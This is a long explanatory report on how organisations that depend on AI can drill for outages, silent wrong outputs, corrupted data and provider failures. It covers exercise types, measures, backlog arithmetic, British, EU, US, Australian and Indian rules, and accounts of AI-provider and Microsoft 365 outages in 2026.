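# Drills for AI outages, wrong recommendations and corrupted data in organisations that depend on AI

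## What organisations rehearse and how exercises differ

Organisations that depend on artificial intelligence can rehearse its failure by switching off an AI service for a morning, inserting wrong answers among correct ones, restoring a database from backup or swapping one model for another, then checking whether work continues. Most of the methods come from emergency management and IT disaster recovery, which had established forms of exercise well before offices used AI. AI adds its own difficulty, because a model can keep answering promptly while its answers are wrong.

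A hypothetical motor insurer's claims office receives 80 claims an hour. An AI agent (a program that uses a language model to read files and operate other software) reads each claim, looks up the policy and proposes a payment, which a human handler confirms or changes. The handlers can clear 100 claims an hour with the agent, but it stops at 10 a.m., leaving them to work by hand at 30 an hour.

### Four ways the AI can fail

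Unavailability is the easiest failure to imagine. The handlers see an error message or a proposal box that stays empty, and they notice within minutes because they cannot continue their work. The IT team learns of it at about the same time from an uptime monitor, a program that sends the service a request about once a minute and raises an alarm if no reply comes in time. Overload is a milder version in which proposals might take four minutes instead of ten seconds. The monitor detects this too if somebody has set a limit for delay.

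Now suppose that the agent keeps running at 10 a.m. but starts to ignore the excess, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. For a £900 repair with a £500 excess, it proposes £900 instead of £400. This is a silent failure, in which the AI keeps answering on time and in the usual form, but wrongly. The queue is short, and a claimant who has received £500 too much has little reason to call, though a handler who reworks the sum may spot the mistake. Underpayments would probably bring complaints within days.

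Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls the gradual version silent degradation and gives the example of a credit-scoring model at a firm that moves into a new group of customers. The model scores every application on time and every availability measure stays normal, while its decisions fit the new customers less and less well. Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, a post for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance with contributions from the vendor Rubrik, adds that such errors may surface only through an audit, a customer's complaint or a regulator's inquiry. Both sources reason from how these systems work and give no count of how often this happens. The mechanism is still hard to dispute, because an uptime monitor checks whether a reply came back, and in a silent failure one always does. To catch the claims agent's mistake, the insurer would have to watch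 for a jump in the average payment or feed the agent test claims with known answers, which reveal only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include.

Corrupted data causes a failure that is even harder for the handler to notice. Overnight, a faulty update to the policy database marks 3,000 lapsed policies as live, and in the morning the agent proposes payments on some of them. A handler who doubts a proposal opens the policy record and finds that it agrees with the agent, but only because both rely on the same table. The monitor shows the agent and the database working normally. The first person to notice is likely to work outside the claims office, perhaps an accountant whose count of live policies does not match the premiums received. Switching the agent off does not help, since handlers working by hand would read the same bad records. If the corruption is in the past claims used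 to train the model, restoring the database does not fix the model, and the insurer needs a rollback, a return to an earlier version that it trusts. In either case, somebody has to find out when the corruption began and reopen the claims decided since.

The remaining failure starts at the provider, the outside company that supplies the model. If the provider withdraws the model, requests begin to fail and the alarm goes off, as in the 10 a.m. stoppage. The provider may have announced the date months earlier to an email address that nobody reads, so whoever handles the supplier's notices ought to be the first to notice. If the provider changes the model instead, handlers might see longer explanations, more claims referred for investigation, a comma in a sum where the payment software expects a full stop, or nothing unusual at all. Shelby points out that a customer who reaches a model through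 an external interface cannot see inside it and may get a new version without notice. Leach treats a provider's change to a model's behaviour as a change to the customer's own live operation, which should prompt fresh evaluation and monitoring.

Existing lists of scenarios cover some AI failures better than others. *SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing* (2022), in the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, lists five scenarios that firms should consider. They include corrupted data, the loss of third-party services and the loss or reduced provision of technology, but none plainly describes a system that runs normally on sound data but gives wrong answers. PwC's consultancy guidance, *Rising to the AI resilience challenge* (2026), comes closer, with testing for drift, overload, corruption and dependency failure.

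### Fallback and impact tolerance

A fallback is the way a service continues, by hand, with simpler software or with another model, when its AI is unavailable or no longer trusted. The claims office might have all three: handlers with a spreadsheet, an old rules program that settles windscreen claims, and a contract with a second model provider. These protect against different failures. The second model would help during an outage at the first provider, but not if the policy table were corrupted, because it would rely on the same table. Any of the three may also exist only in a plan, and a fallback that has not been tested may not work when it is needed.

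How quickly the fallback must work depends on the impact tolerance, the most disruption to a service that an organisation has decided it can accept. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, requires every tolerance to include a length of time and asks firms to consider other measures as well. The PRA (2022) gives the example of a service that must not fall below a certain percentage of its normal capacity for longer than a stated period. It also treats a service that keeps running with insufficient integrity as outside its tolerance. Shelby would make this explicit for AI by having firms decide beforehand how inaccurate a model may become before they count the service as failed. For the claims office, the tolerance might allow no more than eight working hours below half the normal volume, and no more than two payments in a hundred wrong by over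 £50. Without the second limit, the agent that ignores the excess could run for a month without breaching the tolerance.

The PRA also notes that continuing a service through a disruption can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot be sure its data is correct. A claims office therefore has to rehearse deciding whether to suspend its service as well as keeping it running.

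### From tabletop to planted error

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which a team talks through its response to a scenario. For example, a facilitator tells the claims manager, the IT lead and somebody from the legal department that the agent stopped at 10 a.m., and they explain what they would do. Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006), in *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimate that an exercise lasts two to eight hours and takes one month to plan, or three if it is large. A facilitator and a note-taker are usually enough to run it. Grance, Nolan and colleagues prefer a short scenario, because participants tend to pick a long one apart instead of responding to it.

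FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, describes a basic tabletop, in which the scenario stays fixed, and a more advanced one, in which scripted messages change the situation during the discussion. Each message is an inject, a new piece of scenario information, true or misleading, that the organisers give participants during an exercise. Grance and colleagues give the example of a vehicle carrying backup tapes that is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. For a silent failure, a misleading inject is often more useful, such as "The provider's status page shows no problems", which is true but will tempt the team to look elsewhere. A tabletop shows whether people agree on who decides what, without putting any real claim at risk. It cannot show whether anybody would have noticed the failure, because the facilitator begins by announcing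 it.

A walk-through of the written steps takes little more effort. On a quiet afternoon, two handlers follow the fallback procedure line by line, opening the spreadsheet, logging in to the old rules program and ringing the emergency number. They are not timed and process no live claims. The result is a list of dead links, expired passwords and steps that assume a colleague who left last year. The handlers' speed in a walk-through is a poor guide to their speed when 80 claims an hour are coming in.

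The office needs a simulation for that, in which staff do their jobs on a copy of the system with made-up or old claims. The closest equivalent in Grance and colleagues is the functional exercise, which runs from several hours to several days and usually takes three to six months to prepare. It needs a director, controllers who release the injects, data collectors, and simulators who play absent parties such as the model's provider. The organisers know the right answer to every claim, so they can measure errors as well as time, and they can corrupt the copied database without harming anyone. The main weakness is that participants know they are in an exercise, so they watch for trouble more closely than they would on a normal day.

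Switching off the AI during real work gives the most believable estimate of how much the fallback can handle, but it delays real claims. Even if the handlers change over instantly, two hours by hand at full load leave 100 claims waiting. Confining the switch-off to a team that takes a tenth of the claims cuts this to about ten. The PRA states that scenario testing should not create a material risk of disruption, and expects firms to assess that risk before they test on live systems. Testing at a quiet hour reduces the risk but makes the test less demanding. The PRA also expects tolerances to hold at peak times, and *Scenario Testing* (2021), from the Investment Association, the trade body of British fund managers, suggests peak periods and simultaneous incidents as ways to make a scenario severe enough. An organisation can start with quiet hours and work towards peak ones, or rehearse the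 peak in simulation.

Unannounced planted errors imitate a silent failure more closely than any other exercise. A planted error is a known mistake placed among real AI outputs to measure how often reviewers catch it. The insurer might add 20 proposals that ignore the excess to a fortnight's work and count how many the handlers correct. Because the handlers do not know which proposals are false, the count reflects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own judgement or the evidence. The exercise takes a modest amount of staff time but needs careful preparation. The errors must look like ones the agent would really make. Somebody must also hold back the payment when a handler confirms a false proposal, and remove every planted record afterwards so that the exercise does not corrupt the data. Staff may feel that their employer has set a trap. Telling them that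 planted errors occur, without saying when, is fairer but makes them somewhat more watchful than usual. The method does not test whether the fallback works.

FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US government's general doctrine for exercises, describes seven types of exercise, from seminar to full-scale exercise, and has no equivalent of the planted error. It was written with fires, floods and attacks in mind, emergencies that are usually obvious when they happen. FEMA uses "drill" narrowly, for an exercise of a single operation or function. In the wider sense, a drill is any exercise in which people carry out the response to a failure rather than only discuss it, including simulations and live switch-offs.

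### What to measure

Seven measures cover most of what these exercises can yield.

| Measure | What the organisers record | Where a usable figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the start of the failure until a person first suspects it | Unannounced exercises |
| Time to decide | From suspicion until somebody with the authority stops or overrides the AI | Simulation or live exercise; a rough idea from a tabletop |
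| Time to switch to the fallback | From the decision until the fallback finishes its first piece of work | Simulation or live switch-off |
| Work completed | Cases finished per hour on the fallback, compared with a normal hour | Live switch-off, or simulation at a realistic load |
| Error rate | Share of finished cases that are wrong, compared with a normal day | Any exercise with known right answers, or a later recheck |
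| Detection rate | Share of planted or known errors that reviewers catch | Planted errors, or simulation with errors built in |
| Time to return to normal | From the start of the failure until the organisation trusts the AI again and has cleared the backlog | Exercises that run on past the AI's return |

The last of these is easy to underestimate. Suppose the claims office's agent stops at 10 a.m., and staff take ten minutes to notice, fifty to decide and an hour to switch to working by hand. By noon, when manual work begins, 160 claims are waiting. The handlers then fall behind by another 50 claims an hour until the agent returns at 4 p.m., when the backlog is 360. With the agent running, they clear 100 claims an hour while 80 arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 20 an hour. Catching up after the six-hour outage therefore takes eighteen working hours. Leach would also require staff to check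 that the restored system's output is sound before this recovery begins.

Time to notice is easier to measure in an exercise, where the organiser knows to the minute when the failure began. In a real silent failure, nobody knows this until investigators reconstruct it, sometimes weeks later. Detection rates need careful interpretation because the samples are usually small. If handlers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, the rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%, too wide to tell a good team from a mediocre one. Organisers should also count the correct proposals that handlers wrongly reject, since a handler who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

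### Plans, systems and people

A drill can examine a plan, a technical system or the ability of the people who do the work. Grance and colleagues therefore use separate terms. A "test" checks a system or component, for example by cutting the power to a server to see whether it recovers. An "exercise" simulates an emergency to check a plan, and "training" teaches staff their roles under the plan. All three belong in one programme because each reveals different faults, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

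The insurer's engineers may show in a test that requests pass to the second model within ninety seconds, then find during a real outage that nobody in the office has the authority to order the change. An afternoon's tabletop exercise might settle who has that authority without revealing that the second model cannot open the insurer's scanned forms. Neither would show whether the handlers can still assess a claim without the agent. The 2006 guide had little need to cover this, because it deals with plans for restoring computers and assumes that staff know their ordinary jobs. Where the agent has drafted every settlement for two years, some handlers may never have worked one out from a blank form.

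## Why an untested fallback may not work, and what rules require

Handlers who have never settled a claim from a blank form may struggle to do so when an AI system fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised the same concern about operators who watch over automatic controls in process plants, and took some further examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they ought to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has removed the daily practice that would have kept up their skill.

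Bainbridge explained why operators who only monitor a process may struggle to take it over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This physical skill fades with disuse, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for years may no longer have it. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor replacement. A sudden takeover also leaves operators no time to learn what the process is doing. Those who ran plants by hand might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for it.

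Monitoring does little to maintain these abilities, and people are bad at it. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write a log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing them. She also argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The claims handlers are in a similar position, since they confirm a payment much faster than they could work one out.

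She recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, train on a simulator. A primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of the process, but operators needed a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most successful automation might need the most training, because it gives operators the least practice. She also warned against making the computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Drills that plant errors may carry the same risk.

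Bainbridge's argument rests on a small number of studies, and she did not measure how fast skills fade. She was writing about older automation, and office work with AI involves little that resembles the fine timing needed to adjust a valve. Her point about knowledge applies more easily, though how much depends on what work the AI leaves to people. She noted that frequent alarms keep operators in practice. Similarly, staff at a contact centre whose AI passes on a third of its requests get steady practice, though mostly on awkward cases, while handlers who only confirm the AI's proposals get much less.

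### When a fallback is fictional

Shelby applies similar reasoning to AI in banks and insurers, and distinguishes a trustworthy system from a resilient service. Standards for trustworthy AI cover whether a model is accurate, fair and well documented. Resilience means that customers still receive the service when the model fails. A credit-scoring model might pass every fairness check while depending on one outside provider, with no rehearsed way to score applicants if that provider goes down. In Shelby's view, the specialists who assess models and the teams responsible for resilience rarely share a register. A firm may therefore check an AI for bias without recording which service would stop without it.

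His framework begins with that record. For each important service, the firm lists every AI component it relies on, including those inside purchased software, which are easy to miss. It then ranks each component by criticality, which is how badly the service would suffer if the component failed, and by substitutability, which is how easily the service could go on without it. Shelby calls a component substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay, degradable if the service could drop back to manual work or simple rules within its impact tolerance, and irreducible if no workable fallback exists. Together the two scales give four tiers.

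| Tier | Component | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly critical, irreducible | Attention from the board, plans for leaving the provider, and engineering work to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | Highly critical, degradable or substitutable | A tolerance for running without the AI, and regular rehearsal of the fallback |
| 3 | Less critical, irreducible | Containment, and a watch for the component spreading into critical services |
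| 4 | Less critical, substitutable | Ordinary monitoring and change control |

A customer-service assistant belongs in Tier 2 if the firm still has a contact centre that can take over its work. A model that monitors transactions belongs in Tier 1 if the firm has scrapped the rules program the model replaced and has no other way to monitor them.

The next step is to add the limit on wrong outputs to the impact tolerance. If wrong outputs exceed that limit, the organisation switches to the fallback even though the AI is still answering.

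Shelby regards the fallback as the most important part of the framework and the part firms most often neglect. Human oversight counts as a safeguard only if the firm has enough people who can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to stay able. If the firm has let the manual process decay, he calls the fallback "fictional" and treats the component as irreducible, regardless of its entry in the register. A component's tier therefore depends on whether staff can take over the work, which nobody can verify from the register. After one afternoon's drill, the customer-service assistant might move from Tier 2 to Tier 1.

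Finally, the firm adds up everything that depends on the same provider. One company's model might run the customer assistant, several staff tools and the document checks for new customers. Even if none of these is critical on its own, they would all fail together.

Shelby's framework is a proposal, illustrated with three stylised cases. He reports no firm that has used it and acknowledges that the tiers depend on qualitative judgement. His conditions for a human fallback are still useful, because a drill can check them by counting how many requests staff clear in an hour and how many of their answers are right.

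### A contact centre without its AI for four hours

Suppose a contact centre receives 1,000 requests an hour. Its AI resolves 700 and passes 300 to the staff, who can handle 350 an hour. The staff have spare capacity on a normal day, and under the continuity plan they take over if the AI fails.

If the AI stops for four hours and staff switch over instantly, they can answer only 350 of the 1,000 requests that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows to 4 × (1,000 − 350) = 2,600 requests. When the AI returns, staff still have 300 new requests an hour to answer, which leaves them capacity for 50 from the backlog. If only staff clear it, they need 2,600 ÷ 50 = 52 hours, or more than five working days in a centre that opens ten hours a day.

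The same calculation works for other figures. Let A be the requests that arrive in an hour, M the number the AI resolves, H the number staff can handle, and T the length of the outage in hours:

Backlog = T × (A − H)

Recovery time = T × (A − H) ÷ (H + M − A)

Staff capacity appears in both the top and bottom of the second formula, and a small cut greatly reduces the spare capacity on the bottom. If managers cut capacity by a tenth, from 350 to 315, the backlog grows only to 2,740, but spare capacity falls from 50 an hour to 15 and recovery takes about 183 hours instead of 52. With a capacity of 300, staff never catch up. Shelby sees such cuts as the main risk in his own contact-centre example, where a firm may be tempted to shrink the human team because the assistant is doing well.

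A drill can replace some of these assumptions with measurements, while others have to come from elsewhere.

| Input | Assumed figure | Where a better figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requests arriving | 1,000 an hour | Existing logs for a normal day; a live drill for repeat calls from people who got no answer |
| Requests the AI resolves | 700 an hour | Existing logs, with a recheck of a sample to see whether the answers were right |
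| Staff capacity without the AI | 350 an hour | A switch-off drill, or a simulation at full load |
| Staff capacity once the AI is back | 350 an hour | A drill that continues until staff have cleared the backlog |
| Length of the outage | 4 hours | Past outages; a drill cannot measure it |
| Share of the backlog the AI can clear | None | A technical test with stored requests |

Staff capacity during an outage may differ from capacity when the AI is running. With the AI running, staff see only the requests it could not resolve. Without it, they also receive the 700 it normally handles, which may be simpler but which newer staff may never have answered. If a drill showed that staff managed only 250 requests an hour during an outage, the backlog would reach 3,000 and take 60 hours to clear, even with the usual spare capacity of 50 an hour once the AI was back.

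How much of the backlog the AI handles could make a bigger difference. If it resolved its usual 70% of the waiting requests, staff would need about sixteen hours to clear the remaining 780. The AI would have to work above its normal load, and it could process only requests the centre had stored in a form it can read, which excludes calls from customers who hung up after twenty minutes.

### People, a second provider, or waiting

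Keeping people ready to take over from the AI is expensive. If each member of staff handles ten requests an hour, the centre has 35 people on shift and would need another 65 to replace the AI completely. Few managers would pay 65 people to wait for an outage. Having the existing 35 practise without the AI for four hours every quarter would take 560 staff-hours a year, and customers would get slower service each time.

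A second AI provider may be cheaper, and if the switch works it could handle all 700 requests an hour. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Johnny Yu, a research manager at the market-research firm IDC, suggests that organisations intending to rely deeply on AI use several models, with a means of switching between them. He thinks they have few other ways to keep AI available. As far as he knows, though, login credentials and the state of a conversation cannot simply pass to another model, so a customer halfway through a request may have to start again. Shelby suggests placing a common interface between the firm's software and the model, and avoiding features that only one provider offers.

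The second provider helps only if the same failure has not affected it. The two companies may rent computers from the same cloud firm, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions in early September 2026. Switching to the second provider would not fix wrong customer records or the insurer's corrupted policy table. A second model also gives staff no practice in answering requests themselves, and they need that practice to recognise a bad answer from either model. This is probably the best reason to pay for human practice even where a technical fallback works well.

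Yu also doubts that most organisations depend on AI to this extent. He thinks AI is usually an accelerator rather than a core component of applications, so a company should restore its critical services first after a disaster. Yu is an analyst, and the article gives no figures to support his judgement. ITPro itself describes AI as operational infrastructure for many businesses. Shelby cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in November 2024, in which about three quarters of British financial firms already used AI. The figure is nearly two years old and measures use, so it doesn't show how many services would stop without AI.

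Where Yu is right about a particular use, waiting may be the best fallback. For example, a legal team that uses AI to summarise contracts can spend a day reading them itself, though more slowly, and one morning's trial without the AI is enough to confirm this. The team should repeat the trial from time to time, because people can come to depend on a convenience without anyone deciding that they should.

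A second provider makes most sense for high-volume work where wrong answers are easy to correct, such as questions about delivery dates. Keeping staff in practice is worth the cost where a mistake is serious or hard to reverse, where the organisation relies on a person to check the AI, or where the likely failure is bad data that would affect any model. The contact centre could reasonably do both, sending routine requests to a second model and keeping its 35 people in practice for urgent ones such as stolen bank cards. ITPro's advice to design fallbacks in advance and test them applies to both.

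### Which rules require a test

The British, American and Australian texts do not name a drill in which staff switch off an AI and carry on without it. Britain has the clearest duty to test in general, which applies to financial firms. Binding provisions in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook, marked R, require a firm to keep a testing plan and carry out scenario testing, which assesses whether each important service would stay within its impact tolerance during a severe but plausible disruption. The firm must test regularly, after a material change to its business, and after improvements that followed an earlier test. It must then identify weaknesses and make the necessary improvements. The type of test appears only in the guidance, marked G, which gives paper exercises, simulations and live systems as examples. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2024) lists the firms covered,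 including banks, building societies, payment institutions and insurers under the Solvency II regime.

The PRA's rulebook also requires firms to test regularly, in proportion to their size and complexity. In its supervisory statement, the PRA expects more frequent tests from firms that change their operations more often, which could well include firms bringing in AI. It also wants firms to test some scenarios they expect to push them beyond their tolerance, so that managers learn where the limits are. The duty still applies when a firm uses an outside provider. The PRA expects contracts for important outsourced work to require both sides to test their contingency plans, and the FCA holds the firm responsible for the quality of a test even when the provider carries it out.

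Neither regulator mentions AI in these testing provisions, but Shelby reports that the FCA applies its resilience rules to AI as it does to any other technology. On that reading, if an insurer's important claims service depends on an AI agent, the insurer has to include the agent in its scenario testing. The test could be a discussion in a meeting room, without switching anything off.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. According to Shelby, it requires them to test their resilience, report incidents and manage outside suppliers. He says it also covers AI that supports a financial service, because such AI counts as information and communication technology. He does not describe any requirement to hold drills with the AI switched off.

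The EU's AI Act covers many more sectors and deals with human oversight. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) summarises the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and the overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Sharma and Pursiainen mention no duty to rehearse losing the AI, but they call for substantial investment in simulation training and exercises. An organisation would struggle to show that its overseers are competent if they had never had to take over.

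These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU scheduled them for August 2026 and August 2027, then postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The postponement was still provisional when Shelby wrote, but the law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

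American guidance is more specific about AI but voluntary. *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central list of outcomes in the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The outcomes include having contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI from outside suppliers, considering workable alternatives that don't use AI, and making clear who is responsible for deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. An organisation could achieve the last of these by showing that it can turn the AI off, without finding out whether its staff can work afterwards.

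A 2024 NIST supplement on generative AI comes closer to recommending drills, suggesting that organisations regularly rehearse their response plans for outside AI services. It also recommends setting policies for testing fallbacks, which may include manual processing, and checking that incident responders keep up their skills. NIST is revising the main framework. US work on AI incidents was at an early stage in May 2026, when *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) outlined the problem.

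Australia has a firmer rule for its government agencies. Under Statement 33, *Create business continuity plans*, they must develop plans to keep critical systems operating during disruptions. The plans must cover risks to AI operations, backup and recovery, and the statement also calls for "testing business continuity plans for relevance". The main duty is still to have a plan. Because the statement specifies no exercise, an agency might satisfy the testing part by reading through its plan and correcting what is out of date.

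The most explicit call for AI drills is in an August 2025 committee report published by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI). It recommends that financial firms run regular continuity drills for failures peculiar to AI, such as data drift, in which new data no longer resembles the data that trained the model, and concept drift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes. It also proposes that people check a sample of the AI's decisions, perhaps 1%. A failing model, it adds, should be able to signal that it is unavailable and start the backup process. This would turn a silent failure into an outage, in line with Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. The report does not name a switch-off drill, but it recommends periodic tests of fallback workflows, which would be difficult to run realistically with the AI still working.

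## What real outages and model withdrawals showed

A provider's outage tests its customers' fallbacks on real work, at full load and without warning, conditions that a drill can rarely reproduce. But nobody is in place to time the response, so most of the evidence comes from status pages, press reports and companies that sell monitoring or security products.

### Three AI providers on one morning

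On Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT began returning errors within about an hour and a half of each other. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) reported that morning that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

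| Company | Start | End | What failed | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.23 a.m. | 9.16 a.m. | Claude's website, coding tools and API (the interface through which other software calls the model) | "Infrastructure issue" |
| xAI, also called SpaceXAI | About 6.30 a.m. | 10.05 a.m. | Grok on the web, on phones and on X, and two US APIs | Outage at its Memphis computing centre |
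| OpenAI | About 7.43 a.m. | 9.15 a.m. | ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | Routing error |

The end time of OpenAI's outage is the least certain. According to Xinhua, the company fixed the routing error at 8.17, after 34 minutes, and later recorded a second period of errors. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed* cites a report that full service returned to all three products only by 12.38 p.m.

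Anthropic and OpenAI described their problem as "elevated errors", which means that some requests failed while others succeeded. This is harder to handle than the complete stop at 10 a.m. in the claims office, because a handler whose third attempt works has a reason to keep trying, and a manager has a reason to delay switching to the fallback.

The companies have confirmed only part of the connection between Grok's failure and Claude's. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis that SpaceX had obtained when it bought xAI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) describes more than 220,000 Nvidia chips there, which Anthropic planned to use for Claude Pro and Max subscribers. The two services failed within about seven minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI afterwards apologised to its "impacted compute partners",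 so a shared cause is plausible. However, SpaceXAI named neither Anthropic nor Colossus 1 in its statement, and Anthropic did not say which infrastructure had failed. Claude's API also returned errors, although the Memphis chips were meant for subscribers. Anthropic may have moved work between data centres, but it has not said so.

It is even less certain that OpenAI's outage was connected to the others. Some users on X suggested that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since OpenAI's problems began 80 minutes after Claude's, but OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention a surge. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no failure of their cloud services that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*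 concluded that nobody had demonstrated a shared failure further up the supply chain.

### What a second provider would have been worth

If the insurer's claims agent had run on Claude with Grok as its fallback, both would have been unreliable by about 6.30, and their failures would have overlapped for about two and three-quarter hours. If the fallback had been OpenAI, handlers who opened ChatGPT in a browser would have had a little over an hour before it began to fail too. An agent that called OpenAI's models through the API might have kept working, because the errors OpenAI reported were in ChatGPT and Codex.

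The case for a second provider usually assumes that the two fail independently. If each is disrupted for 1% of the year, about 88 hours, independent failures would overlap for 0.01% of it, or roughly 53 minutes. Claude and Grok were disrupted at the same time for longer than that in one morning. A single coincidence does not prove that their failures are linked, but it gives customers good reason to find out where both providers rent their computers before assuming independence. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers cannot judge this risk properly while providers leave the causes unclear.

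The coding tool Cursor, which offers models from several providers, also had problems that morning and attributed them to the failures at Grok and Claude. Access to several models evidently did not protect it completely, though its users may have been able to switch models by hand. Google's Gemini might have been a fourth option. Users reported trouble with it, but Google confirmed no general outage. IBTimes Australia does mention a fault affecting newly created API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the service. A firm that signed up for Gemini during the emergency could have run into that fault, and would have had a better chance of using the service if it had set up and tested its account in August.

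A drill can test the account, the access key and the switch to a second provider, but not whether that provider will have enough capacity when the first provider's other customers are switching too. If the speculation about ChatGPT is right, the fallback is weakest at such times.

### Microsoft 365, 12–13 November 2026

The larger outage of the autumn began in ordinary software. In its final post-incident report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) traced it to a latent defect in Windows code on the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online, its email service. Microsoft had introduced it in July with a fix for those servers. Under certain loads, parts of a Windows process waited on each other for the same resource until the server ran out of processor time and memory.

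Microsoft blamed a Microsoft 365 outage on a bug in an update that had passed its load tests and run worldwide for more than three months. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. A simulation on a small copy of a system can miss a fault for the same reason.

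An automatic safeguard then moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateway that also served email, while nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service and North American use was approaching its daily peak. According to Microsoft's final report, the company would normally have coped with all three conditions together. With the defect present, however, servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the next healthy servers, and those failed in turn. More than 80% were unresponsive within two hours. The Teams move was itself a fallback, and ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna describing such moves as part of normal operations. An organisation that tests each fallback separately would not discover what happens when one service's fallback moves traffic onto another service's equipment.

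El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers took three hours, until 19.20 UTC, to establish that the problem was missing servers and not a spike in traffic. The usual rollback was little help because Microsoft's tools could not quickly reverse a change made several months earlier. A rollback drill that only reverses a recent change would not have exposed this problem. Engineers wrote a new update to restore the old behaviour, then took each server out of service, restarted it, applied the update, restarted it again and returned it to use. Servers that came back too early failed again under the waiting traffic.

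Press figures for the length of the outage differ because they measure different things.

| Measure | Period (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Email lost at one customer | 16.20 on 12 November to about 10.00 on 13 November | Nearly 18 hours |
| Microsoft's period of active impact | 16.20 on 12 November to 16.10 on 13 November | 23 hours 50 minutes |
| Start until Microsoft declared the incident resolved | 16.20 on 12 November to 04.15 on 14 November | 35 hours 55 minutes |

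The first row comes from *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, in which Redmond (2026), a Microsoft 365 specialist, describes experiencing the outage. The last row uses the closing time from 365Fanatic's summary of the final report, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), and includes the time Microsoft spent monitoring the service and clearing delayed email. An organisation should use its own times when it compares an outage with its impact tolerance. If the tolerance for email were 20 hours, Redmond would have stayed within it, but other customers would not have.

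### Copilot without its mailbox

Microsoft's final report lists Copilot, its AI assistant, among the affected services. Accounts differ on how badly it failed. ITPro lists it among the services many users could not reach. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports Microsoft's explanation that Copilot remained largely accessible but lost some features that depend on Exchange. When those features failed, Copilot had lost access to email, but its underlying model may have been working normally.

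Switching from Copilot to another assistant would not have solved the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer connectors that let their assistants search a customer's Microsoft 365 account, and both companies reported errors in these connectors during the outage. Anthropic said its mail, calendar and search tools failed on many requests, so someone who wanted a summary of a long email thread could not rely on Claude to produce one.

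Long chains of services can be unreliable even without a shared fault. Yashraj Erande of the consultancy Bain & Company told Shinde, Das and Dutt (2026, *Business can't be usual as tech outages pinch, firms reassess risks*) that a business process can be available only 96–97% of the time even when every system in it meets a very high availability target. For example, if a process needs thirty systems, and each works 99.9% of the time independently of the others, all thirty work at the same time about 97% of the time. An AI assistant that needs a login service, a mailbox, a document store and a model adds links to such a chain.

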